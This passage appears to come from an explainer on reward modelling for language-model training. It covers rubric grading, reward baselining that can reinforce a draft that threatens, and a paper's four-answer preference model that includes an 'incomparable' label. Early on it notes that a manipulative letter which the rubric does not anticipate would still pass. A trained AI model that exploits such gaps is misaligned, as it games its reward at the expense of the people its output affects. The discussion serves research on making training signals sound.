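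Once someone has written a rubric, grading each response is inexpensive because a language model does it. Writing the rubric is harder because the author has to foresee the relevant wrongs. A letter that manipulates the aunt in a way the rubric doesn't list will pass.

Training can also discard the verdict after the rubric has recorded it. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do, removes a meaningful zero point as well as an arbitrary constant. If all four drafts are threats with rewards of −5, −5, −4 and −6, the third has a reward of 1 after subtraction and becomes more likely, as it would with rewards from a Bradley-Terry model. The same happens with scores from an outside option or a pair of anchors. To prevent this, the developer can discard groups in which every draft fails, add an acceptable response to the group, or impose a separate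 constraint as *Safe RLHF* does.

### A label for incomparable responses

None of these methods lets an annotator report that two responses can't be ranked. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets annotators answer that the first response is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The paper contrasts this with *Safe RLHF* and later methods, up to 2026, that ask about each objective separately. Its annotators give only one answer per pair, so the only extra requirement is another answer option.

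The reward model gives each response several scores, one for each objective. For two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between the responses on each. The four answers get these strengths:

- First is better: (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- Second is better: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ × |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β

The probability of each answer is e raised to its strength, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four strengths. If one response is better on one objective and worse on the other, d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs and "incomparable" becomes likely. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, the formula reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

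The hard choice from the will shows how it works. Protect could score 8 for the aunt's safety and 0 for her independence, and Decline could score 0 and 8. Protect Plus, with its phone number for free legal advice, adds 3 to both of Protect's scores. With α at 2, β at 0 and γ at 0.5, the model predicts these answers:

| Comparison | First is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
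| Protect or Decline | 0.3% | 2.5% | 96.8% |
| Protect Plus or Decline | 6.4% | 2.4% | 91.2% |
| Protect Plus or Protect | 70.4% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Two identical letters | 9.6% | 71.1% | 9.6% |

This reproduces the small-improvement pattern, and it distinguishes equality from conflict, which an even split can't do.

The extra structure makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly can have a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. Training may therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the share of incomparable answers. The developer must also know the number of objectives in advance.

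Even perfect data wouldn't fully determine the annotators' values. With two objectives, the data wouldn't show which is safety and which is independence, or how large the conflict between them is in absolute terms. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well, and only the total across objectives is certain. The model also uses that total to decide whether one response is better, so it adds safety to independence as if they had a common unit. Someone who thinks the two are incommensurable would accept the new button but reject the formula behind it.

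The paper is mainly theoretical. It includes an illustration in a simple grid world but no moral or safety data. The learned scores lead to a set of policies, none of which can be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, so someone still has to choose among them. The formula also uses only the differences between responses' scores, so "incomparable" has the same limit as a tie. An annotator could give that answer about two ways of protecting the aunt or two ways of exploiting her, and the developer couldn't tell which unless the annotator also had a button for rejecting both.
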